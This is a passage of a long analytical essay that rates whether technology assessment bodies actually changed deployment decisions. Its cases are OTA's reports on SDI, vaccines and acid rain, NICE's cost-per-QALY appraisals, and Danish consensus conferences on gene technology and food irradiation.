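In June 1984 the deputy secretary of defense, William Taft, asked OTA to withdraw Carter's paper. Three groups of experts, including one at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had criticised the paper's technical content in detail. Gibbons gave the paper and the Pentagon's criticisms to three outside reviewers: the physicist Charles Townes, the retired air force general Glenn Kent and the former defence official William Perry. All three advised against withdrawing it, and OTA did not withdraw it. *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner 1984), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, gives the fullest account of the quarrel. Warner opposed the paper and objected that none of the three reviewers was sympathetic to strategic defence.

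Warner also accused Carter and OTA of publishing secrets. Carter argued that the important features of these weapons followed from well-known physics, so an unclassified paper could describe them adequately. The FBI did not investigate, and told Hatch that it would need a request from OTA's board or one of the agencies involved. According to Warner, the Pentagon was reluctant to ask because it would have had to identify the sensitive passages in public.

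Warner's complaint about procedure was stronger. Newspapers and politicians treated the paper as OTA's official verdict, although OTA had issued it as a background paper, which did not need the board's approval. It cost $29,700, just under the $30,000 the director could spend without asking the board. Warner also counted about four opponents of SDI for every sympathiser on the advisory panel for the 1985 report. These facts made it easier for SDI's supporters to dismiss the paper, but they do not show that its physics was wrong, and the 1985 report, which went through OTA's full procedure, supported its main conclusion.

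The Pentagon had more control over the 1988 report because much of it was classified. OTA delivered the secret version to Congress at the end of August 1987 and then spent months negotiating over what the public could read. The Defense Department refused to release the last three chapters, which covered ways of defeating the defence. OTA published their tables of contents and main conclusions, and complained in the preface that the department's position "stifles rational public debate".

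In *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1988), the Heritage Foundation argued that newspapers had misread the warning about software by reporting that failure was likely. It had good support for this, because Gibbons and the head of the SDI office, General James Abrahamson, had written a joint letter to *The Washington Post* explaining that a significant probability of failure did not mean failure was likely. But Heritage then understated the warning by calling the chance of failure "remote". OTA had never given a number, but a significant probability is one large enough to take seriously, so it can't be remote.

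Heritage's better argument was that even an imperfect defence could be worth having. If it stopped 30 per cent of the warheads, Soviet planners could no longer be sure of destroying their targets and might be less willing to attack. OTA's reports had left that possibility open. By 1988 the two sides disagreed more about whether an imperfect defence was worth its cost and risks than about whether the United States could protect its cities.

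### Did the reports reduce the money?

Congress gave SDI less than the president requested in every year from 1985 to 1993. The table shows the Defense Department's part of the programme in billions of dollars, rounded.

| Fiscal year | Requested | Appropriated | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 22% |
| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 27% |
| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 33% |
| 1988 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 31% |
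| 1989 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 20% |
| 1990 | 5.6, later cut to 4.6 | 3.6 | 36% of the first request |
| 1991 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 36% |
| 1992 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 21% |
| 1993 | 5.4 | 3.8 | 30% |

SDI's appropriations fell short of requests by an average of 29 per cent, according to *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993), a history of the programme by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO). This shortfall is a poor measure of Congress's doubts about SDI. GAO criticised the executive branch for planning on "unrealistic and overly optimistic funding requests", and an inflated request produces a large shortfall even if Congress is fairly generous. The appropriation more than doubled between 1985 and 1987, after Carter's paper appeared.

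The yearly figures do not match OTA's reports very well either. The shortfall grew after the 1985 report, which is consistent with OTA influencing the budget. But the shortfall was smallest in fiscal 1989, the first budget Congress settled after the public version of the 1988 report came out. The administration had asked for less that year than the year before, which probably explains the smaller shortfall better than OTA's reports do.

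The deficit is a strong rival explanation for the middle years. In December 1985 Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which threatened automatic cuts if the deficit exceeded fixed targets, and SDI was a fast-growing item in a defence budget that had stopped growing. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Committee Cuts ‘Star Wars’ Funding* reports that the Senate Appropriations Committee voted 26 to 1 to approve $3.4 billion for fiscal 1987 instead of the $4.8 billion requested. The chairman, Mark Hatfield, a longstanding critic of nuclear weapons, cast the only vote against. The 26 in favour, including SDI's supporters, backed a sum that was well below the request but a large increase on the year before.

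Congress was also hearing doubts about SDI from other scientists. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an SDI advisory panel in 1985 because he believed that nobody could ever trust the software. OTA later put Parnas on its own advisory panel, so its 1988 warning partly repeated an already famous criticism. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society concluded that beam weapons needed at least another decade of research before anyone could judge whether they would work. That panel also had access to secret information, and it included scientists from the weapons laboratories.

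The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 was another obstacle. It banned the United States and the Soviet Union from developing, testing or deploying space-based missile defences. The Reagan administration proposed a looser interpretation that would have allowed more testing, but in 1987 Congress in effect limited SDI's tests to those allowed under the traditional interpretation. This restricted the technology, but the restriction came from a treaty older than any of OTA's reports.

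Finally, the threat that SDI was meant to counter changed. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush redirected the program from defending against a massive Soviet attack to defending against small or accidental ones, and the Soviet Union dissolved at the end of that year. In May 1993 the new defense secretary, Les Aspin, announced the "end of the Star Wars era" and gave priority to defending troops abroad against shorter-range missiles. The government had spent about $30 billion by then. OTA's reports were most relevant to the decision whether to build the first phase against the Soviet Union, and that decision never reached Congress in its original form.

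The claim that OTA restrained the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) is rated "not shown". It passes the tests of timing and addressee, because the reports came out while Congress was setting the budgets, and Congress had required the last one by law. The main trace of influence is the uproar over the reports, which proves that officials took them seriously but does not connect them to any sum of money. The counterfactual is weak, because the deficit, the treaty, the physicists and the Soviet collapse all pushed toward restraint too, so SDI might have been restrained without OTA.

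OTA may still have influenced how people thought about missile defence, by making it harder for politicians to promise a perfect shield. But even this is uncertain, because the SDI office told OTA that it had never aimed for a leakproof defence.

### Acid rain, and two reports that Congress passed over

Famous cases such as lie detectors and missile defence may exaggerate OTA's influence. OTA's admirers also often mention its vaccine studies, which concerned what public insurance should pay for, and its work on acid rain. Coal-burning power stations released sulphur dioxide, which fell as acid on lakes and forests hundreds of miles away. In 1984 OTA reported on what different cuts in emissions would cost, which states would pay for them and which would benefit. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 then required annual emissions to fall 10 million tons below the 1980 level and let power companies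 trade permits to emit.

The order of events is consistent with the claim, and OTA had written for the committees that handled the bills. But senators had proposed cuts of 8 to 10 million tons in the early 1980s, before OTA reported. Opposition from Reagan and from coal states held up the law, and the coal states' most powerful defender, Robert Byrd of West Virginia, led the Senate's Democrats. In 1989 George H. W. Bush, who had promised to act on acid rain, became president, and George Mitchell of Maine, who had sponsored acid rain bills for years, replaced Byrd as majority leader. OTA's six-year-old report does not explain why the deadlock broke when it did. Economists and environmentalists outside OTA also did much to promote the trading scheme. Unless a committee document links the final target to OTA's analysis, this claim is "not shown" as well.

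Congress went against OTA's advice on the space station. In November 1984 OTA reported that it had found no compelling case for building everything NASA wanted in a permanent station, or for building it soon. Congress had first funded the project a few months earlier, and it kept funding it through repeated redesigns and cost increases. Astronauts have lived aboard the resulting International Space Station since 2000.

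The other case is more like that of the polygraph. In 1987 OTA studied employers' use of computers to count keystrokes and time telephone calls, and found that American law put few limits on it. Over the next few years, members of Congress introduced bills that would have required employers to tell workers about the monitoring and restricted how employers used the results. Business groups opposed the bills, and none became law.

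## What happened when assessment guided public payment for health care?

OTA's best claim to have changed a deployment decision concerns a pneumonia vaccine. In December 1980, 15 months after OTA published an analysis of the vaccine's costs and health benefits, Congress agreed to pay for the vaccine through Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and certain others. This was the first exception to the 1965 Medicare law's exclusion of vaccines and other preventive care.

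Health technology assessment (HTA) is the study of whether a medical technology works and is worth its cost, and governments often use it to decide what to pay for. OTA entered the field in 1975, when Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits asked it whether costly new medical technologies should have to be justified before general use. Banta and Behney (2009), in *Office of Technology Assessment health program*, recall that few individual technologies directly concerned Congress, so the programme mostly studied general policy. Medicare was an exception, because Congress decided by law which kinds of care it covered. Banta and Behney ran the programme, so their account of its influence needs checking against other evidence.

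### What a year of healthy life cost

In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration licensed a vaccine against the pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and can also infect the blood and brain. Merck began selling it in February 1978. Manufacturers sold about 3 million doses that year but only 1.6 million the next. One likely reason for the drop was that Medicare would pay to treat an old person's pneumococcal pneumonia but not to prevent it. In April 1978 the Office of Technology Assessment began a small study of the vaccine's costs and benefits under Medicare. The study grew into *A Review of Selected Federal Vaccine and Immunization Policies* (1979).

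The analysts used cost-effectiveness analysis, which compares the extra money a treatment costs with the extra health it produces. They measured health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of healthy life. OTA counted a day ill in bed as 0.4 of a healthy day, and a day ill but out of bed as 0.6. The net cost was the price of vaccination plus the cost of medical care in the extra years that vaccinated people would live, minus the savings on treating pneumonia. The analysts divided the net cost by the QALYs gained to get the cost of a year of healthy life.

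For Medicare, OTA assumed that 21.5 per cent of people aged 65 and over would get the vaccine, the same share that got influenza shots in 1975. Medicare would spend about $58 million on vaccination and $10 million on later illnesses, and save $42 million on pneumonia. The net cost of $26 million would yield about 22,000 healthy years, at roughly $1,200 each. OTA repeated the calculation for society as a whole, including the medical bills that patients and other insurers paid.

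| Age | Net cost ($ million) | Healthy years gained | Cost per healthy year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 | 23.5 | 300 | $77,200 |
| 5–24 | 24.3 | 440 | $55,300 |
| 25–44 | 42.7 | 1,870 | $22,900 |
| 45–64 | 36.7 | 6,400 | $5,700 |
| 65 and over | 22.6 | 22,400 | $1,000 |
| All ages | 150 | 31,400 | $4,800 |

The vaccine was much better value for old people because they are more likely to catch pneumonia and to die of it. A small child's protection would probably have worn off decades before it was most needed. Even for an old person, the average gain was only about a day and a half of healthy life, because most of those vaccinated would never have caught the disease.

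These figures depended heavily on assumptions. The cost of a healthy year across all ages was $4,800 if protection lasted eight years, as OTA assumed, but $14,800 if it lasted three years and $500 if it lasted a lifetime. OTA also assumed the vaccine worked equally well at every age, and admitted it had no acceptable data to support this. About 70 per cent of the people vaccinated in the trials lived abroad, and several trials used groups such as South African gold miners, who caught pneumococcal pneumonia unusually often.

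Vaccinating old people appeared to cost society slightly less than not vaccinating them, but only if the analysts left out the cost of treating survivors for other illnesses later in life. Either choice is defensible, but a member of Congress would find it easier to vote for a vaccine that saved money.

### From the report to the law

In the autumn of 1979, just after OTA's report came out, members of Congress introduced the first bills to cover the vaccine. The report had listed amending the Medicare law as one option. According to Banta and Behney, Merck then put the report in a special cover, and its representatives took a copy to every congressional office to show that Congress's own advisers thought the vaccine good value. Merck and two other drug companies had supplied consultants for the study, though OTA had also consulted government scientists and academics.

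Congress was particularly interested in what coverage would cost Medicare. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation, concluded in its own study that Medicare would lose money on the vaccine at first and save money later. Congress passed Public Law 96-611 in December 1980, and Medicare began paying for the vaccine on 1 July 1981. Administration officials had meanwhile discussed rescinding the measure, at first because they doubted the vaccine's efficacy and later because of its early costs, but that effort failed in the summer of 1981.

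These dates come from the Office of Technology Assessment's *Update of Federal Activities Regarding the Use of Pneumococcal Vaccine* (1984), which also reports that Congress "referred to" the 1979 study in its deliberations. This is still OTA's own account, but it is better evidence than a manager's memory because OTA wrote it within four years of the vote, for a House subcommittee, about a public record that anyone could check. A passage from a committee report or the floor debate would be better still. The only source for the story of Merck's tour is Banta and Behney, who are vague about what the representatives said.

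It is harder to say what Congress would have done without OTA. Medicare had excluded vaccines for 15 years, and in 1978 the government's immunisation advisers had said they knew too little about this one to make definite recommendations. The medical case alone would probably not have persuaded Congress to make an exception. But Merck had good reason to lobby for coverage whatever OTA wrote, and the Congressional Budget Office could have supplied credible figures. The claim that OTA helped win coverage for the vaccine is rated "plausible". It passes on timing and addressee, and narrowly on trace, but the counterfactual is too uncertain for a stronger rating.

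### Did more people have the vaccine?

Medicare coverage did not produce a lasting rise in vaccine sales in its first few years. Manufacturers sold 1.8 million doses in 1980 and 2.3 million in 1981, the year Medicare began to pay, but only 1.2 million in 1982 and 1.3 million in 1983. These figures include doses for younger people and unused stock. Doctors also gave each patient the vaccine only once, so the keenest patients may already have had it. Even so, payment does not seem to have brought in large numbers of new patients. OTA estimated in 1984 that 20 to 25 per cent of people over 65 might have had the vaccine, and considered that estimate high. The government's target for high-risk groups was 60 per cent by 1990.

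The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) blamed the advisers' lukewarm recommendations and the public's ignorance of the disease. The publicity was also poor. The government told Medicare's members about the new benefit in a leaflet sent with their Social Security cheques. The leaflet did not mention pneumonia, and it went out in January 1982, six months after coverage began and after the autumn, when people worry most about chest infections. OTA had warned in 1979 that payment might not raise demand without a campaign to inform patients.

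Banta and Behney write that Medicare's preventive services "undoubtedly had large health benefits", but early sales of this vaccine give little support to that claim. Congress's decision to pay was a deployment decision, but its main early effect may have been to move the cost of vaccination from old people to the government.

### Influenza vaccine and screening

At least one observer complained to OTA that Congress had chosen the wrong vaccine. The immunisation advisers recommended influenza vaccine for old people much more strongly than the vaccine Congress chose. Congress had considered covering influenza vaccine in 1980 but left it out, probably because of the cost of a shot every year. OTA's staff agreed with the complaint and published an analysis in 1981 that found influenza vaccine highly cost-effective.

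Banta and Behney say that Congress covered influenza vaccine "after a period of time", which was 12 years. In 1987 Congress ordered Medicare to try paying for the vaccine in selected areas, and made permanent coverage depend on whether this proved cost-effective. Medicare began covering the vaccine everywhere on 1 May 1993. OTA's analysis came early enough to influence the decision and reached the right people, but the government's own trial explains the decision much better, so the claim that OTA influenced it is rated "not shown". The trial is a good example of an assessment with a formal role in a decision, meaning that a rule requires the decision-maker to follow the assessment, wait for it or answer it.

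After the vaccines, the House Ways and Means Committee, which helps to write Medicare law, asked OTA to analyse other preventive services for old people. According to Banta and Behney, Medicare added the services that OTA found cost-effective and left out the others, such as cholesterol screening. The dates loosely fit this account. Medicare began to cover regular screening for breast cancer in 1991 and for bowel cancer in 1998, but did not cover routine cholesterol tests until 2005.

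The pattern is only limited evidence that OTA influenced Congress. Medicare excluded preventive care unless Congress passed a law to include it, so Congress could match a negative finding by doing nothing. Cancer screening also had many other advocates, including doctors and patients' groups. Without a committee document that ties one of these laws to OTA's figures, the claim of influence is "not shown" here as well.

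Banta and Behney thought it unwieldy to need a separate study and a separate law for each service. In 1990 OTA suggested that Congress let an office in the executive branch analyse preventive services and have Medicare cover those that passed. The suggestion had little effect at the time, but in 2008 Congress adopted something similar. It let the health secretary extend Medicare coverage to preventive services that an independent panel of experts had recommended, though the panel judges medical benefit and not cost.

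### The National Center for Health Care Technology

The US Congress had already tried giving assessors a regular role in Medicare's decisions through the National Center for Health Care Technology, which it created in 1978. Blumenthal (1983), in *Federal Policy toward Health Care Technology*, says OTA's early health reports partly inspired the center. That is some independent confirmation of OTA's influence, although creating another advisory body does not by itself change which technologies people use.

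Medicare may pay only for care that is "reasonable and necessary". When officials doubted whether a new test or treatment qualified, they used to consult government doctors and outside experts informally, and the answers were often slow or poor. The new center took over this job. It cleared a backlog of several dozen questions and answered more than 70 requests in about three years. It advised against payment in about 40 per cent of its opinions, and Medicare's administrators followed its advice in almost every case, although they did not have to.

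University researchers credited some of these decisions with saving Medicare between $100 million and several billion dollars. The range is too wide to give a precise figure, but it suggests that the savings were large compared with the centre's three-year budget of $7.8 million. Medicare could already refuse treatments before the centre existed, so some of the savings might have happened anyway. The claim that the centre changed what Medicare paid for is "plausible" because there is a clear record of requests and replies, but nobody knows how many of the rejected treatments the old system would have covered.

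The centre did much less well at its other work. Congress had authorised $73 million for it, intended mostly for research, but gave it only about a tenth of that. Its research programme never grew beyond about 20 projects, partly because few people outside government could see how it would benefit them.

The centre's opponents were better organised than its supporters. The American Medical Association argued that only doctors could judge which treatments worked, and portrayed the centre as the start of government control over medicine. The Health Industry Manufacturers Association, which represented 450 device makers, feared that a bad review could ruin a small company. Staff at the National Institutes of Health, who ran a rival office, told congressional aides that the centre was unnecessary.

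Two senior officials in the incoming Reagan administration already disliked the centre. David Stockman, the budget director, had opposed its creation as a congressman and called its supporters "latter-day Luddites". Richard Schweiker, the health secretary, had tried as a senator to keep it out of decisions about payment. Congress renewed the centre's legal authority in 1981 but gave it no money, and it closed that October.

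Even so, Blumenthal found that advising on payment was the centre's most durable function. Some officials at device makers privately supported it, because Medicare would decide what to pay for anyway and they preferred it to have good information. Soon after opponents got the centre abolished, the government revived the same function in a smaller and less conspicuous unit.

### NICE and the price of a healthy year

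England has given its assessors more power than either American body had. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which the government set up in 1999, appraises new medicines after the drug regulator has licensed them. If NICE recommends a treatment, the National Health Service (NHS) in England must by law fund it, normally within three months. If NICE rejects a treatment, it remains legal, but the NHS usually does not provide it.

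NICE's committees work out how much more a new treatment costs than current care for each quality-adjusted life year (QALY) it adds, and compare the result with a threshold. In April 2026 the threshold rose from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000. A drug that costs £11,000 more than current care and adds the equivalent of a third of a healthy year costs £33,000 per QALY, which was too expensive under the old range but may pass under the new one.

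The threshold is a range because committees use some judgement inside it. DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) explains that under the old rules a drug was expected to cost less than £20,000 per QALY, and that between £20,000 and £30,000 a committee also considered how uncertain the evidence was and how innovative the drug was. NICE uses a separate threshold of £100,000 to £300,000 for treatments of ultra-rare diseases. NICE does not automatically reopen old refusals when the threshold rises.

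NICE recommends 91 per cent of the treatments it evaluates, or about 70 a year. It could still have a strong influence on what the NHS pays, because companies know the cost-effectiveness threshold before they apply and can lower their prices to meet it.

Lenacapavir, an injection given every six months to prevent HIV, is an example of a treatment whose price stayed too high for NICE. The drug regulator approved it in December 2025. Bone (2026) reported in *NICE rejects long-acting HIV prevention treatment lenacapavir for NHS use* that NICE published draft guidance against it on 9 September 2026, while accepting that it reduced the risk of HIV more than the existing pills. The campaigner Simon Collins objected to the decision but also blamed the manufacturer, Gilead. In *NICE fails to approve lenacapavir for HIV PrEP*, Collins (2026) wrote that Gilead's price put the drug above roughly £30,000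 per QALY, and that the company had not accepted a limit like the one on a rival injection, which the NHS offers to only about 1,000 people a year.

The change in the threshold also helps show what would have happened without NICE. If the NHS would have bought the same medicines anyway, a higher threshold would make no difference to patients. NICE expects to recommend three to five more medicines a year because of the change. In November 2026, the drug industry's trade body estimated that 15,000 patients a year could benefit (Marshall 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). Both figures are estimates, and the trade body has an interest in a large number, but there is little doubt that the change increases access to medicines. Before 1999, local health authorities made their own choices, so patients in one area could get drugs that their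 neighbours could not. The claim that NICE's appraisals change what the NHS funds is "well supported", because the legal duty establishes who must act on an appraisal and makes its effect on funding traceable, and appraisals are designed to come before the funding decision.

Critics of cost per QALY mainly object that extending the life of someone with a lasting disability produces fewer QALYs than extending a healthy person's life, so the method can put disabled people at a disadvantage. In 2010 the U.S. Congress barred Medicare from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers. The United States must still choose between treatments when money is short, but the rule makes those choices less explicit.

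### How ministers and companies get round NICE

British ministers have overridden NICE when a refusal became too unpopular. In 2002 NICE decided against beta interferon for multiple sclerosis, but the health department then agreed with the manufacturers to supply it through the NHS. From 2011 to 2016 the government ran a separate Cancer Drugs Fund, which spent more than £1 billion, much of it on drugs that NICE had rejected or had not yet appraised.

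The 2026 threshold increase was a more thorough intervention, because ministers changed the rule instead of making an exception to it. The government announced it on 1 December 2025 as part of a trade deal with the United States, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*. It was the first formal increase since NICE began. NICE (2025) said the change was meant to "improve the operating environment for pharmaceutical companies". NICE could not act on the increase until the government amended regulations to let the health secretary direct NICE on thresholds.

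The government raised NICE's figure for the value of a healthy year by £5,000 to support an industry and reach a trade agreement, not because anyone had found that a healthy year was worth more. NICE's committees now apply the new figure with the same care as before. It is reasonable to defend the government's role because taxpayers fund the NHS, so elected ministers ought to decide how much it spends on health, as NICE's chief executive has said.

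Companies can also keep negotiating after a rejection. NICE rejected two drugs for Alzheimer's disease, donanemab and lecanemab, but by July 2026 its committees had met four times to discuss them and the manufacturers were in talks about possible NHS use (Marshall 2026, *Pharmaceutical companies in talks with NICE about access to Alzheimer's drugs*). The talks may lead to a lower price, which would be a success for NICE, or to a concession to public pressure. Long appraisals also keep patients waiting. In November 2026 NICE and the NHS were piloting a scheme to cut the initial assessment from 12 months to six (pharmaphorum, *UK pilots shorter NICE appraisal for new medicines*).

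### Does a formal role explain the difference?

NICE has had far more effect on the treatments it appraises than OTA had on missile defence. Health care is an unusually easy place for an assessor to have influence, so the legal duty to fund what NICE recommends may not explain the whole difference. The government pays for treatment, so it can act on a finding without regulating anyone. Assessors only have to judge whether it should pay for one treatment for one group of patients. Companies also have to run clinical trials to get a licence, so assessors start with data that nobody could have had about a missile shield.

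OTA's work on vaccines is a fairer comparison, because it had all of these advantages but no formal role. Congress acted on one vaccine within 15 months but took 12 years to act on the other, which had stronger medical support. The advantages evidently did not guarantee that anyone would act on a good study. Medicare's administrators, by contrast, followed the national centre's advice almost every time.

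However, the centre's advice was not binding either. Medicare's officials had asked for it because they had to pay or refuse claims, whereas a congressional committee could receive an OTA report and do nothing. An assessor may therefore gain as much influence from advising someone who has to decide as from a law that requires its advice to be followed.

Another weakness of the comparison is that governments choose when to give an assessment body a formal role. The NHS works within a budget set by ministers, who had reasons to want a respected body to take some of the blame for refusals. The centre had offered Medicare's officials the same protection, and Blumenthal counts this among the reasons they supported the centre. Some of the influence that seems to come from the formal role may instead come from the government's earlier decision to limit what it would pay for.

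## What did consensus conferences change in Denmark and elsewhere?

The Danish parliament was free to ignore the reports from the Danish Board of Technology's consensus conferences, whereas the NHS must by law fund what NICE recommends. The British sociologist Anthony Giddens nevertheless wrote in 2007 that the conferences had "directly influenced parliamentary decisions". But Horst and Irwin (2010), in *Nations at ease with radical knowledge*, looked at Danish practice and found it very hard to identify recommendations that had gone directly into public policy.

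### How a consensus conference works

Consensus conferences began in the United States in 1977 as meetings at which specialists tried to agree on the value of a medical technology. The Danish board replaced the specialists with lay citizens. Hendriks (2005) writes in *Lay Citizen Deliberations* that the board wanted to help policymakers better understand a new technology's social setting and to stimulate informed public debate.

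The Co-Intelligence Institute's *Consensus Conference* reproduces the board's description of the procedure, including its criteria for a suitable topic. The topic must matter to society at the time, need expert knowledge, have clear limits and raise unsettled questions of attitude. The board did not require that anyone be about to decide on it.

The board then invites, for example, 1,000 randomly chosen adults. It picks 14 of those who want to take part, so that they differ as much as possible in age, sex, education, occupation and home region. The panel is varied but not representative, because it includes only people willing to give up three weekends to discuss a topic such as food irradiation.

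The panel spends two of those weekends preparing. Its members read briefing material, get to know each other, settle the questions for the conference and help choose the experts. Marris and Joly (1999) explain in *Between Consensus and Citizens* that members normally choose from a list the organisers have drawn up. The organisers therefore keep a good deal of influence over what the panel hears.

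The conferences are open to the public and usually last three days, though some have lasted four. On the first day, 12 to 15 experts give talks that answer the panel's questions. The next morning the panel presses individual experts for clarification, and the audience can ask questions too. The panel then withdraws to write, often until late at night, and looks for wording that every member can accept. Perko (2025) distinguishes this kind of consensus from a majority vote or a negotiated deal. The board's guidelines allow minority opinions only where the panel's views differ very widely.

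On the last day, the panel presents its document to the experts, the audience and the press. The experts may correct factual errors but may not change the panel's opinions. The board then sends the document to members of parliament along with the experts' papers. The board expects organising the conference to take about a year.

*Local steps in an international career* (Seifert 2006) lists 23 of these conferences that the board had held by 2003, on subjects from infertility and fishing to road pricing. Only a few feature in claims about what Denmark allowed or paid for.

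### Gene technology in 1987

The first conference, in 1987, was about gene technology in industry and agriculture. Afterwards, the Danish parliament decided not to fund animal gene technology in a research programme. This is probably the best-known example of a consensus conference changing policy. It counts as a deployment decision, though a small one, because the technology lost public money but scientists could still work on animals with other funding.

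The claim passes the checks on timing and addressee, since the conference came first and parliament controlled the programme. It is harder to show that parliament would have acted differently without the conference, because Danish politicians were already wary of gene technology. The Scientist's *Danes Ban Genetic Release* describes a 1986 law that banned releasing genetically engineered organisms into the environment unless the environment minister approved a special case. Other countries mostly relied on advisory rules at the time. Campaign groups had also started a public debate on the subject before the board chose it.

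On the other hand, the 1986 law concerned organisms that might escape, and a parliament worried about escaping microbes would not necessarily have objected to laboratory research on cattle or pigs. The decision was also narrow enough that one report could plausibly have caused it. A reference to the panel in the parliamentary papers on the research programme would help to settle the matter. The wording of those papers could also be compared with the panel's document, which the board published as a report in 1987. *Consensus conferences and technological animals* (Klüver 1998) lists that report alongside one from a 1992 conference on animals alone. Without a reference to the panel in the parliamentary papers, the claim is "not shown", though it is the most promising of the Danish cases.

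### Irradiated food in 1989

Irradiation exposes food to ionising radiation, which kills bacteria and insects and stops vegetables sprouting. In 1981 three international bodies, including the World Health Organization, concluded that any food was safe to eat after a dose of up to 10 kilograys, a measure of the radiation energy food absorbs. The IAEA Bulletin (1989) reported that a large international conference in Geneva in December 1988 agreed that irradiation could reduce food poisoning and losses after harvest. Eighteen governments added statements of support or reservation.

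The Danish lay panel met five months later, from 22 to 24 May 1989, in the parliament building in Copenhagen. The board organised the conference with parliament's research committee. Parliament then adopted a policy against irradiating food, except for dry spices, and Denmark has kept to it. The timing is consistent with the conference having influenced the policy, and the panel could hardly have had a better audience than a committee that helped run the event.

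Other countries' policies are the best guide to whether Denmark would have chosen the same policy anyway. *Food irradiation*, in Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, includes a June 1989 survey of national rules that covers Norway among others. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, listed the positions of several European Union members shortly before the EU adopted common rules in 1999.

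| Country | Policy on irradiated food | Consensus conference on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Dry spices only | Yes, 1989 |
| Norway | Spices only (1989) | No |
| Sweden | Banned | No |
| Germany | Banned | No |
| Britain | Sale banned in early 1989, later allowed | No |
| France, Belgium, Netherlands, Italy | Allowed for some foods | No |

Denmark's nearest neighbours all restricted irradiation at least as strictly as Denmark did, and none of them had consulted a lay panel. This suggests that Denmark would probably have restricted it even without the conference.

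The main evidence on the other side comes from Britain. It still prohibited the sale of irradiated food in January 1989, but Daly (*Irradiated Foods*, 1989) expected this to change because expert committees had found the process safe and several European countries already permitted it. That October, a minister told the House of Commons that a seminar of experts had confirmed the food's safety, in line with a recent government decision (Hansard, 1989). Ireland's expert committee on food safety reached the same view in December and repeated it in the Food Safety Advisory Committee's *Irradiated Food Second Report*. A Danish government that had asked only scientists might therefore have moved towards permission as well.

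The EU's 1999 rules on food irradiation ended up similar to Denmark's. The common list of foods that every member state must allow to be irradiated has only one entry, dried herbs, spices and vegetable seasonings (European Commission 2020). The Commission was supposed to propose more foods, but the list did not change. But the EU let countries keep their existing permissions for other foods, so if Denmark had allowed irradiated fruit or poultry in 1989, EU law would have let it continue.

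The claim that the panel restricted irradiation in Denmark is rated "not shown". A 1989 parliamentary document that relied on the panel's conclusions would raise the rating to "plausible", but a stronger rating would still be difficult to justify given the example of Norway, Sweden and Germany.

### Genetic tests and modified food

The board's favourite example was a ban on genetic testing for employment and insurance. It mentions the ban in its description of the method, where it credits the conferences with leading to new regulation. The board did not say which conference or law it meant, so the claim fails the check on trace. Austria banned the same uses in a 1994 law, three years before its first consensus conference. This claim is also "not shown".

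The Danish Board of Technology sometimes claimed influence before anyone could know whether it had any. Its 1995 conference on gene therapy, which treats disease by altering a patient's genes, was meant to find out whether lay people thought Denmark should allow the treatment. The board's *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy* (1995), published a month later, states that the panel had contributed to parliament's "upcoming decisions".

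In March 1999 a panel of 14 considered genetically modified food. It saw few or no immediate advantages but thought that some might emerge later, and it wanted very strict regulation instead of a complete ban. According to *Danish Consensus Conference on Genetically Modified Foods* (Gakhal and Chen, 2020), the panel also wanted full information for consumers, action against monopolies, and more public research so that regulators would know as much as manufacturers. Gakhal and Chen found no information on whether any of this entered policy.

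Three months later, in June 1999, Denmark did join a major restriction. Together with France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg, it declared that it would block new EU approvals of modified crops until the EU had rules on labelling and on tracing modified ingredients. That is reasonably close to what the panel wanted. But Greece, Italy and Luxembourg had not held a consensus conference, and European consumers were by then strongly opposed to modified food. The claim that the 1999 panel changed what Denmark allowed is "not shown".

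### What Danish politicians made of the conferences

In *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, Joss (1998) took a more systematic approach than looking for individual successes, sending a postal questionnaire to members of the Danish parliament and interviewing some of them in depth. A representative opinion poll then measured public awareness of the conferences. Awareness mattered because the board wanted to stimulate public debate, and a conference that few people have heard of is unlikely to do so.

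Joss concluded that lay participation should help elected institutions assess technology, not replace their own assessment. Joss thought it was more likely to be effective where it was connected to a strong and articulate civil society, meaning the associations, unions and campaign groups through which citizens organise themselves. This is sensible, but it makes the influence of the conferences harder to isolate, because politicians in a country with strong campaign groups would have come under pressure over gene technology with or without a lay panel.

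In a study like this, members of parliament can say whether they knew of a conference and found it useful, but they are less reliable on how they would have voted without it. Some may also be too polite to say that a citizen panel was a waste of time.

Lassen (2018), in *Listened to, but not heard!*, searched the parliamentary debates of 2002 and 2015 for three kinds of concern about modified food that were prominent in Danish public discussion. Fundamental objections, especially the feeling that modified food is unnatural, were missing from both debates. The 2002 debate took place only three years after the board's conference on modified food.

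The two studies are compatible, since politicians may value consensus conferences and still leave out what much of the public cares about. Lassen did not set out to measure the effect of the 1999 conference, but the finding does count against the hope that a lay panel will bring the public's worries into parliament. The procedure may be part of the explanation. A panel that has to agree on practical recommendations for politicians will find it easier to ask for labels and inspections than to say that a technology feels wrong, and the 1999 panel's main recommendations were practical.

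Lassen was already sceptical in 1999, when, in a passage Seifert quotes, Lassen suggested that Denmark's public debates and conferences had perhaps done more to secure a peaceful introduction of biotechnology than to shape it. If so, they may have made deployment easier, though that would be as hard to prove as the claims that they restricted it.

### Copies in Britain and the United States

By the end of 1999, organisers outside Denmark had held at least 19 consensus conferences. According to Marris and Joly, ten of these were about genetically modified crops or food. The board had designed the method for technologies that were still taking shape, but by the late 1990s companies were already selling modified maize and soya. Marris and Joly conclude that many governments adopted the method to get out of a controversy that their usual procedures had failed to settle.

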